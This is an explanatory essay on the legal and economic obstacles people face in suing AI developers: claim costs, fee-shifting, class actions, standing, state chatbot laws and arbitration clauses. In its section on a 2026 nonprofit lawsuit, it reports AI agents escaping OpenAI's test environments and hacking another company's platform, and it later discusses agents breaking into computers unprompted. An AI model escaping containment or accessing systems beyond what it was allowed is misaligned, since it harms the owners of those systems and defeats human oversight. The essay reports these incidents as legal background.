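# How ordinary people can enforce their rights against AI developers: costs, damages, class actions, proof and complaint bodies

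## Why a legal right against an AI developer can go unused

Many legal rights against artificial intelligence (AI) companies go unused because pursuing a claim often costs the victim more than the harm did. Ordinary people enforce these rights much as they do against banks or landlords: they sue, join a collective lawsuit, or complain to a public body that can act for them. Most of the rights come from laws older than AI. Developers are the companies that build AI models and systems. Deployers are the businesses and public bodies that use those systems on or for other people, such as an employer that screens job applicants with software.

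In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), announced a lawsuit and described an illustrative subscriber to Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel. In April 2024 the subscriber bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 and left automatic renewal on. The following January Microsoft emailed to say it was adding AI features and raising the price to A$159. A second email, on 13 April, told the subscriber to cancel or pay, and six days later the plan renewed at the higher price. Microsoft was still offering existing customers the old plan at A$109, under the name Classic and without its AI assistant, Copilot, but according to the regulator customers could discover this only by starting to cancel.

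If those allegations hold, the subscriber has a good claim for A$50, but a lawyer would cost far more than that. A subscriber who lost would normally have to pay the other side's costs too. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026) describes a man who sued Microsoft under the same consumer law over three emails, in a dispute unrelated to AI. The court saw no reasonable prospect that he could prove the emails misleading, dismissed the case before trial and ordered him to pay Microsoft's costs. The subscriber's claim may be stronger than his, but A$50 is too little to justify risking such a bill. A small-claims tribunal would be cheaper, but the subscriber would still have to learn that the Classic plan existed and spend hours on the claim. The subscriber therefore has little reason to sue alone, and will get money back only if someone else takes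 up the matter.

### The rights, and who enforces them

Many laws give people rights against AI developers. Privacy statutes restrict the recording of conversations and the collection of face scans and voiceprints. Consumer law forbids misleading customers about a price or what a product can do, and anti-discrimination law covers hiring software that screens people out by age, race or disability. Copyright gives writers and artists a claim if a developer copied their work unlawfully. Claimants also plead product liability (a maker's responsibility for a defective product) and negligence (liability for carelessness). ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026), a law firm's survey of American cases, describes claimants using many of these theories against AI companies, with mixed results. One federal court let rejected job applicants proceed directly against Workday, which sells applicant-screening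 software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Another let voice actors pursue a company over AI clones of their voices but dismissed their copyright and trademark claims. This section covers whether the people these laws protect can use them, not how far the laws should reach.

In private enforcement, the harmed person brings the claim, or a lawyer or organisation brings it on their behalf. In public enforcement, a government body acts, such as a regulator or, in the United States, a state attorney general. The Copilot price rise has led to both. Australia's ACCC sued in a case concerning about 2.7 million customers, seeking penalties and redress. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on 29 July 2026. The price difference in Britain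 is £25 a year. In the United States, private lawyers are recruiting customers.

Some people would leave enforcement entirely to officials. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), an American think tank, argues that deceptive use of AI is already unlawful, that state enforcers already have the powers they need, and that a private right of action (a rule that lets individuals sue over a violation) would hand enforcement to for-profit lawyers. This argument has some merit. According to ZwillGen, the Texas attorney general used ordinary consumer law in 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software hallucinated less than once in 100,000 times. A regulator can also pursue together many losses that no victim would pursue alone. If all 2.7 million Australians renewed once at the higher price and would have preferred the Classic plan, they overpaid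 by between A$108 million and A$135 million in total.

But a regulator chooses which cases to bring and when. The ACCC sued a year after Microsoft announced the price rise, and the British investigation began about eighteen months after the change reached customers there. A case about an identical email sent to millions of people is also among the easiest for a regulator to take on. Regulators are much less likely to be drawn to the case of one tenant whom a scoring program turned down, and if only officials can sue, that case reaches court only if they choose to bring it.

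### When a claim is worth bringing

The decision to sue comes down, financially, to a comparison. Let p be the chance of winning, D the award and C the cost of bringing the claim. Suing is worthwhile when

p × D > C

A valid claim that fails this test is called a negative-value claim because it costs more to bring than the claimant can expect to recover. The Australian subscriber's D is A$50, so the subscriber would lose money by suing if C exceeded A$50, even if victory were certain (p = 1).

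A claim can also go unused because C, the cost of bringing it, is high. Suppose a person can prove a claim for $100,000. The claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000, even though the wrong and the legal right are the same in both cases. If the chance of winning drops to a quarter, the expected award is $25,000, so the claim is not worth bringing even at $30,000.

AI tends to make claims more expensive to bring. An applicant who thinks a manager passed her over because of her age can have her lawyer question the manager. An applicant whom software scored poorly has to find out which factors the software used, which may require an expert to test it and further argument over whether the tests were sound. If the employer licensed the model from a vendor and doesn't hold it, her lawyer must also seek documents from the vendor, which will probably call the model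 a trade secret and fight the request. These costs all go into C, and they arise before anyone has discussed whether she was the better candidate.

Sharing legal costs can make a small claim worth bringing. If 10,000 people have the same claim, $200,000 of legal and expert work comes to $20 each. This is most of the economic case for the class action, a lawsuit in which a few named people sue for everyone with the same claim. One example is a dispute over Claude, the AI system that Anthropic develops. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Max Usage Class Action Lawsuit 2026*, describes subscribers on plans of $100 or $200 a month who say they received far less usage than Anthropic advertised. Someone who had paid for the $200 plan every month since April 2025 would have spent about $3,000 by the time the case began in June 2026, and their loss could only be part of that. Hardly anyone would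 bring a federal lawsuit alone for such an amount. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* reports that the dispute reached court as a proposed class action. By September, Anthropic was asking the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that subscribers had misread what it promised, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

The formula is a fairly good guide to which cases a lawyer will take, but it leaves out some of people's reasons for suing or not suing. Some people sue to clear their name or to make a company stop what it is doing, and others with excellent claims don't sue because they cannot face going through a lawsuit.

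### Who pays the lawyer

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyer, win or lose, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. A person who spends $5,000 on a lawyer and wins $500 therefore ends up $4,500 worse off.

Under the loser-pays rule, usual in England and much of Europe as well as Australia, whoever loses pays at least part of the winner's costs. Write K for the defendant's costs and assume, for simplicity, that the loser pays everything. The claimant then pays nothing after a win and C + K after a defeat, so the test becomes

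p × D > (1 − p) × (C + K)

If each side spends $200,000 on the $100,000 claim above, the claim is never worth bringing under the American rule, however likely it is to succeed. Under the loser-pays rule, it is worth bringing if the chance of winning is above 80%. The loser-pays rule can therefore make a strong claim worth bringing even when it is expensive to prove. It does not help the A$50 subscriber, who would need to be more than 99.7% sure of winning if each side spent A$10,000. The claimant in the first example would also risk $400,000, which most households could not pay. Some statutes therefore make a losing defendant pay the claimant's lawyer but do not make a losing claimant pay the defendant's.

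A lawyer working for a contingency fee is paid only if the case succeeds, usually with a share of the recovery. This lets a claimant with no cash sue, because the lawyer bears the cost of the case. But the lawyer must then weigh the full cost against only a share of the expected recovery. If a $100,000 claim costs $30,000 to bring and has an 80% chance of success, a lawyer working for a third of the recovery can expect about $26,700. That is less than the cost, so the lawyer declines, even though the claim's expected recovery is $80,000.

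Contingency lawyers take small claims only in bulk. *Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike Arbitration*, a recruiting page on the website ClassAction.org, advertises American lawyers who take a percentage of the award and charge nothing if they lose. They want hundreds or thousands of subscribers at once. The page suggests that a claim could be worth $500 or more, depending on the state's consumer law, but this is an advertising figure that no arbitrator has endorsed. The offer covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. It excludes subscribers in California and Texas with the same renewal and loss, presumably because the law there makes the damages too small or the claim too hard.

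### The obstacles in order

Money is one of several obstacles that can stop a claim, and it is not the first to arise. The table lists these obstacles in chronological order, from the harm itself to the wait for a decision.

| Obstacle | How it stops the claim | Tools that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | The person never learns of the harm, or that AI played a part | Duties to disclose; regulators' investigations; opt-out collective cases, which include people unless they leave |
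| No right to sue | Only officials can enforce the law, or the person lacks standing (harm of the kind that entitles someone to bring the case) | A private right of action; failing that, a complaint to a regulator |
| Contract terms | The user has agreed to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, or to a class waiver, which gives up class actions | Legal limits on such terms; mass arbitration; regulators, whom the terms do not bind |
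| Cost | Lawyers and experts cost more than the person can risk | Contingency fees; fee shifting; anti-SLAPP laws, which end lawsuits meant to silence critics early and usually with costs |
| Small loss | The award would not cover the effort | Statutory damages, a sum that the law fixes in advance; class actions; representative actions by approved organisations |
| Proof | The company holds the evidence | Court-ordered disclosure; rebuttable presumptions, under which the company must disprove a fact |
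| Delay | The claimant gives up or runs out of money | Small-claims tribunals; ombudsmen, independent bodies that decide complaints, usually free of charge |

It is hard to measure how many people are unaware that they have been harmed, because they do not report it. In the Copilot case, some customers discovered the Classic plan when they began to cancel, and the ACCC says that their reports, along with comments on forums such as Reddit, alerted it to the problem. Customers can at least see a price rise on a bank statement, whereas job applicants cannot see a low score from a hiring program.

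Contract terms can force people into arbitration even after they have found a lawyer and a group to sue with. Niki Hughes joined a proposed class action accusing the photo-storage company Photobucket of using more than 13 billion stored photos to train AI. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge held in March 2026 that she had to arbitrate. The terms in force when she opened her account included a warning that the company could impose new ones, and the 2024 version contained an arbitration agreement. The judge also put the other plaintiffs' claims on hold until hers are resolved.

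A privacy case that a ChatGPT user filed against OpenAI in May 2026 may depend on where a sentence appears on the homepage. The sentence is a notice that anyone who messages the chatbot agrees to the terms, which include arbitration and a class action waiver. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that a user can type and send a message without reading the notice. If a court holds that users did agree, a claim on behalf of millions of people, at $5,000 per violation, will be reduced to private, individual arbitration.

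Cost deters people well before they reach court. *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), published by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, drew on a survey of about 5,000 adults. Among low-income Americans who had not sought legal help for a problem, 46% cited concerns about cost as a reason, and 53% of all low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. The corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap* reports that they received no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. These figures cover legal problems in general, and a claim that also needs a machine learning expert is unlikely to fare better.

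A claimant without the company's records has a lower p, and getting those records raises C. Delay also raises C, and it can lead a claimant to give up even when the sum at stake is large. Jeffery Battle, of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer, alleging that its Bing search engine and Copilot had confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. He sought $25 million, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. Eleven months later Microsoft asked for arbitration, and the US District Court for the District of Maryland agreed in October 2024, in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*. The judge held that the dispute was covered by the terms Battle had accepted when he opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, together with later updates. He had clicked through one of those updates three months after filing his lawsuit. After fifteen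 months of litigation, the court had decided who would hear the case but not whether Microsoft had defamed him. When Haynes Boone later checked the court's docket, it found no indication of whether the arbitration had finished.

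## Who is allowed to sue under AI laws

Many statutes written for AI give an injured person no right to sue. Defamation law does give the claim to the person defamed, although Jeffery Battle spent fifteen months finding out who would hear his. According to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by the law firm Orrick, the earlier and broader state AI laws relied mainly on attorneys general for enforcement, while several newer chatbot laws let individuals sue the provider.

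### The statutes, sorted by enforcer

Individuals can enforce California's SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction (a court order to stop), reasonable lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

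The claim is against the operator, the business that makes the chatbot available. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states with such laws by June 2026, all of which regulate the operator, whoever built the underlying model. A family harmed by a small companion app that runs on a large developer's model would therefore have an SB 243 claim against the app's maker, which may have little money. Developers face such claims when they run the chatbot themselves. California's definition depends on what a system can do, so it may cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

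Oregon and Washington passed their own versions in March 2026, both effective in January 2027. Oregon's SB 1546 provides the same $1,000 per violation. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, the attorney general cannot enforce it, so enforcement depends entirely on private lawsuits. Washington's HB 2225 is enforced through the state's general Consumer Protection Act. Orrick counts it among the laws with statutory damages, but Gluck found no explicit fixed sum in the bill. The Consumer Protection Act also requires an injury to "business or property" before a private person can sue. A subscription fee may meet that requirement, but a teenager's distress does not.

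*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, which lobbies for startups, describes a much harsher law in Tennessee. By Engine's account, the state made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and allowed private claims for $150,000 against violators.

Only the attorney general can sue under New Hampshire's HB 143. The enforcement clause of the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025) gives the attorney general "the sole right of action", although the bill's title refers to "creating a private right of action" and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) describes it that way. An operator who breaks the law owes the child or parent at least $1,000 per violation, but neither can sue for it. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 90 days to fix the problem. If the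 company offers satisfactory assurances, the attorney general may not sue, and the child recovers nothing under this law.

A violation would be hard to prove in any case, because the operator must know, at the time, that a message to the child is intended to encourage imminent serious harm, such as self-harm or violent crime. A company whose model produced such a message unpredictably could argue that it did not know this.

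Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, rely on public enforcement. California's SB 53 requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties. However, employees can sue if an employer retaliates against them for raising safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Texas's general AI law also leave enforcement to the attorney general. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, and its 2026 revision, SB 189, keeps enforcement with the attorney general.

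| Law | Subject | Who may sue | What an injured person can claim under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Anyone with an injury in fact | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation; injunction; fees |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbots | Anyone who loses money or property or suffers another injury | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation; injunction; fees if the court allows |
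| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | The attorney general; anyone injured in business or property | Consumer Protection Act remedies, with no fixed sum in the chatbot law |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Chatbots that encourage children to do harm | The attorney general | Nothing directly; the attorney general can seek damages for the child |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | The attorney general; employees over retaliation | Nothing, except for those employees |
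| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | The attorney general | Nothing |
| Texas AI law | AI systems generally | The attorney general | Nothing |
| Colorado AI law | AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending | The attorney general | Nothing |

This division makes some sense, because it is hard to name anyone injured by a developer filing an incident report late, while a child whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm is an obvious victim. But that doesn't explain Colorado's law, which deals with decisions about identifiable people.

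### What general law still offers

A person without a claim under an AI statute can usually still sue under older law. In August 2025, before SB 243 became law, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his conversations with ChatGPT. They relied on product liability, negligence and California's Unfair Competition Law. SB 243 would not have displaced those claims, because its remedies add to those in other laws. California has also made such cases somewhat easier. *Calif. Passes New Laws On Children's Use Of Social Media, AI* (Varona, 2025) reports that the state limited the liability defences open to AI developers and users. Under that change, a defendant can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

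A statute that only officials can enforce may still help a private claimant. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as negligence in itself. If a developer publishes a safety framework because SB 53 requires it and then ignores it, the framework is useful to an injured person's lawyer. The claimant must also prove the rest of the negligence claim, including that the lapse caused the injury.

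Legislators can block this route too. New Hampshire's privacy act bars private suits based on a violation of the act, whether brought under "this chapter or any other law" (New Hampshire General Court, 2024).

California's Unfair Competition Law is unusually open because it lets people sue over business practices that some other law forbids. But private claimants must have lost money or property, and they can win an injunction and the return of money but not damages. The law therefore suits subscribers better than victims of physical harm. The litigation over Claude's usage limits includes a claim under this law, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026).

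### Standing

Someone with a right to sue must also have standing. In federal court, this requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, and Congress cannot remove it. The claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked people's files with alerts that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover damages because TransUnion had sent their misleading reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert on their files, but they had no standing to claim for it because TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period at issue. By the same reasoning, someone whom a hiring program falsely labels dishonest may have no federal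 claim for damages if no employer ever sees the label.

The Court compared the 6,332 people to a woman who gets home safely after a reckless driver swerves near her. Goldberg and Hansen quote this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, to argue that a bare violation should never be enough to sue. They overstate an earlier decision, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), about a website that published false details about a man. They write that the Court held the case should be dismissed, but the Court sent it back to the appeals court, which found the man's injury concrete enough for him to continue.

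Judges ask whether the harm resembles one that courts have long recognised, such as damage to reputation or interference with property, and they can disagree. A federal statute forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the news site Raw Story that OpenAI had done this to its articles before training on them, because the site had shown no concrete harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* reached the opposite conclusion in a case that authors brought against Meta, holding that removing the information interfered with a property right and that this was enough of an injury to sue. The authors later lost that claim on other grounds.

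State courts need not follow Article III. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act when a company violates their rights under it, such as by scanning a fingerprint without the required consent, even if they suffer no further harm. California's SB 243 is narrower because it requires an "injury in fact", a phrase that California courts have read in its federal sense in the Unfair Competition Law. A user who was not given a required notice but suffered no harm as a result will therefore probably struggle to collect $1,000 in state or federal court. Oregon's wording is more open to argument because it extends to "other injury".

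Because state and federal courts have different rules on who can sue, lawyers fight over which court should hear a case. A company can often move a large class action from state to federal court. But if it then persuades the federal judge that nobody suffered a concrete injury, the judge has no power over the case and must send it back to state court, where the claim may survive.

### Suing over a harm that may never happen

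On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They asked for two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best at the time of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

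*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose first plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, opens with an incident in July 2026. It describes how hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped OpenAI's test environments and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs also cite later intrusions and the companies' own warnings, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that there is a roughly 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly".

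If those warnings are right, everyone is in danger, which makes it hard for anyone to show an injury of their own. The owners of the systems that agents broke into have more conventional claims, but none of them is a plaintiff. The groups instead allege that they were injured by having to divert resources from other planned work to address the threat, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

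In federal court, an organisation would struggle to establish standing to sue by pointing to the resources it spent opposing an AI developer's conduct. The Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug, that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant did. California's Supreme Court was more generous in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had devoted staff time to countering an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that the staff time could count as lost money or property under the state's Unfair Competition Law, provided that the association was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing to sue.

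That difference probably helps explain the choice of court and statute, but it doesn't settle whether the plaintiffs can sue. The insurer's policy had already affected the association's own members, whereas most of the harm alleged in the AI complaint is still to come. The developers can also argue that groups founded to campaign about technology were just doing their usual work. The July hacking and the other incidents help the plaintiffs, who can say they spent money on something that had already begun.

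Even if the groups have standing, they must persuade a judge that building more capable AI is an unlawful or unfair business practice, and that a court should halt it. They are asking only for injunctions, so no individual would receive money if they won.

### What Congress might add or remove

Congress had passed no general law on AI liability by the November 2026 elections. Swenson reports that President Trump had encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, though he had said he was open to more guardrails. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks, but EconoTimes says it has no mandatory timeline or sanction. An injured person therefore can't enforce the accord, and for now depends on state statutes and ordinary liability law.

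Of three proposals that would make developers easier to hold liable, the AI LEAD Act would do the most for individuals. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let an injured person sue in federal court over a defective design or a failure to warn. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill would restrict contract terms that waive users' rights, and states could still pass stronger protections.

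Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act was still a draft in October, when *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described it. The proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. This could matter to people who have never used the product, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages. The owner has no contract with the developer, and so cannot sue for breach of contract but is also not bound by an arbitration clause.

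Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The existing federal hacking statute already lets some victims sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. But it applies to people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly, so it is hard to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. The bill would help with that problem by creating liability for the agent's conduct, but it would not help people whom AI systems harm in other ways.

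Other proposals would take rights away. The SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill from House Republicans, combines strong preemption, which would override state laws, with no private right of action, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026* (2026). If it overrode a state law that individuals can enforce, they would lose their claim and get no federal one. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order exempted child-safety laws from that recommendation, which might spare much of SB 243. How much individuals would lose depends heavily on the wording of an override, because Congress could override AI statutes and still leave negligence and consumer law alone.

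The elections changed these bills' prospects. Democrats won back control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. Any bill the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead Democrat in the Senate. A Republican bill that overrides state law without letting individuals sue will now be harder to pass, but Trump can still veto any bill the Democrats pass.

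### Attorneys general or private lawyers

Goldberg and Hansen would let only government lawyers enforce any new AI rules. Goldberg manages the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They argue that an AI error may be the fault of the developer, the deployer or the user. An attorney general, they say, can investigate before deciding whom to punish, and can let a company that acted in good faith fix the problem. They say private lawyers have a reason to pursue even trivial violations if there are enough of them. Companies often settle because years of litigation would cost more. One of their examples is a woman who filed more than 600 disability-access lawsuits in five years over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. Engine adds that such claims hurt small companies most.

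They accept that people with real injuries should be able to sue, but say existing law already allows it. The disagreement is mainly about whether people who can show a violation but not a loss should be able to sue, and whether existing law serves the injured as well as they suppose. They wrote in 2025 that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed, but California enacted one, SB 243, that October, and Oregon and Washington followed within six months.

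Supporters of private enforcement point out that an attorney general's office has limited staff and many other laws to enforce. They also worry that government enforcement can change with the administration. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, citing the Trump administration's AI plan, set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. Victims with a right to sue can bring a case whoever is in office. Supporters also argue that victims know things officials don't, because often only the user, and later perhaps the family, has seen what a chatbot wrote.

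Two biometric privacy laws allow a rough comparison of private and public enforcement. Illinois has let individuals sue over the collection of fingerprints and face scans since 2008. Texas adopted a similar law in 2009 but allows only its attorney general to sue. Goldberg and Hansen cite a count by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found 9 Illinois cases in the year before the state's 2019 ruling on injury, 134 in the year after it and more than 200 the year after that. The Texas attorney general brought the first case under that state's law in February 2022, suing Meta over Facebook's use of face recognition to tag people in photos. Private lawyers had sued over the same feature under the Illinois law in 2015.

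Nobody enforced the Texas law in court for thirteen years, which supports the worry about resources. The Illinois figures lend some support to both sides. Individuals had been able to sue there since 2008, but cases surged only after the court ruled that they need not show any injury beyond the violation itself. That fits Goldberg and Hansen's claim that suits without a provable loss account for much of the volume. Neither state's count shows how many cases involved serious wrongdoing, and a single case brought by a state can be very large. Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024, though the money went to the state rather than to the Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned.

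Goldberg and Hansen's best evidence for public enforcement comes from California's consumer privacy law, which allows private suits only over certain data breaches. In 2021 the attorney general reported that 75% of the companies that received a notice to fix a violation had done so. Such notices are a quick and cheap remedy, and may be enough when the violation is a missing privacy notice. But the figure covers only violations the office had noticed, and correcting a violation does not compensate people already harmed.

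California's next chatbot law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, combines the two approaches. According to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, it takes effect in July 2027, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) says that public prosecutors can enforce the law and that a child or parent can also sue. The child must have suffered actual harm. This requirement excludes the suits that Goldberg and Hansen most object to, but an injured child's family can still sue if prosecutors don't.

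## Arbitration clauses and waivers in AI companies' terms

A user with a right to sue under a chatbot law may still be unable to go to court, because many users give up that option when they open an account. A notice near the sign-up button says that anyone who continues accepts the company's terms. Those terms often contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to an arbitrator, usually a retired judge or a lawyer, instead of a court. If the user sues anyway, the company files a motion to compel arbitration. If the two sides made an agreement and it covers the dispute, the judge puts the lawsuit on hold. The arbitrator's decision is final, with almost no right of appeal.

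Most of these clauses come with a class waiver, and many also contain a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable. A user who thinks the agreement is unfair may then have to argue this before the arbitrator rather than a court.

### How the Supreme Court came to enforce these terms

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate as enforceable as other contracts. California courts still used to strike down many class waivers in consumer contracts, reasoning that the waivers let companies cheat large numbers of people out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax they had paid on a phone AT&T advertised as free. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the 1925 Act overrode California's rule, because class proceedings would make arbitration slower and more formal. Justice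 Breyer objected in dissent that no rational lawyer would take on a $30.22 claim.

The Court went further in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013). The restaurant that sued could recover at most $38,549 but needed expert evidence costing at least several hundred thousand dollars. The Court enforced the class waiver even though this was a negative-value claim. It held that the restaurant still had the right to pursue the claim, whether or not doing so was worth the expense. That reasoning disadvantages anyone who needs an expert to test an AI model.

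*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) extended the rule to employees, again by five votes to four. An employer that uses AI to rank or dismiss staff can therefore require each of them to bring a claim individually. Congress has since let people with sexual assault and harassment claims choose court over arbitration, which may help some victims of sexualised chatbots or images. It has not passed the AI LEAD Act, which would limit waivers more broadly.

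### What the companies' terms require

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) send disputes with American users to National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private arbitration provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class waiver, so the Claude subscribers who complain about usage limits could sue in court as a proposed class without first going to arbitration.

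Terms.Law (2026) quotes and analyses the August 2025 terms of Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. Its automated comparison wrongly lists an arbitration clause for Anthropic, so its quotations are safer to rely on than its summaries. The table also covers Google's general terms of May 2024 and Facebook's terms of January 2025. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, has required American users to arbitrate.

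| Company | Where an American user's dispute goes | Class waiver | Opt-out from arbitration | Liability cap | Users in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration through NAM, or small-claims court | Yes | 30 days | The greater of $100 or 12 months' fees | Separate terms |
| Character.AI | Arbitration through the provider JAMS, or small-claims court | Yes | 30 days | The greater of $100 or what the user paid | Exempt from a one-year deadline for claims |
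| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | No | None needed | The greater of $100 or six months' fees | Separate version for UK consumers |
| Google | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | No | None needed | The greater of $200 or 12 months' fees | Local law and courts |
| Meta (Facebook) | Courts in northern California | No | None needed | The greater of $100 or 12 months' fees | Local law and courts for EU consumers |

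xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also requires arbitration. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) describes a clause that users could opt out of by emailing the company within 30 days of opening an account. Opting out is free, but the period is likely to end before anything goes wrong.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Facebook all choose California law. Anthropic's terms also require users to waive "any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". Read literally, this would bar an Oregon user from bringing any claim under Oregon's chatbot law, though a court may well refuse to let a contract override the user's home-state protections.

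The liability caps apply in court as well as in arbitration, and could matter more to an injured person than where the case is heard. But they apply only as far as the law allows, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. A claimant who can prove only ordinary carelessness has a harder argument against a cap.

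### Whether arbitration helps people with small claims

The case for arbitration is that it is quicker than court and costs the consumer little. OpenAI's terms provide for video hearings, and the company promises not to seek its legal fees unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. Under the clause in *Concepcion*, AT&T had to pay at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than the company's last offer. *Fairer, Faster, Better II*, a 2020 study for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, found that consumers won 44% of the arbitrations they started, compared with 30% of court cases. Arbitrations took an average of 299 days, while court cases took 429.

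Those comparisons leave out everyone who never files. For its *Arbitration Study* (2015), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, examined filings with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider of consumer arbitration. Consumers filed about 400 cases a year across six kinds of financial product, such as credit cards and payday loans. Only about 25 cases a year involved consumer claims of $1,000 or less. Of the 1,060 cases that consumers or companies filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators are known to have awarded consumers money in 32, for a total of about $172,000. Many others settled on terms the Bureau could not see.

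The Bureau also found that class settlements from 2008 to 2012 provided $1.1 billion in cash to at least 34 million people, or about $32 each. The 32 consumers who succeeded in arbitration won an average of about $5,400. Arbitration may therefore work acceptably for someone with a few thousand dollars at stake, but hardly anyone uses it to recover $50. The Bureau banned class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, and Congress overturned the ban within months.

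Later figures look similar. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group that campaigns against compulsory arbitration, counted about 1,900 consumers who won money in arbitration in the five years to 2018, although the United States has hundreds of millions of consumer arbitration agreements. That count also omits settlements.

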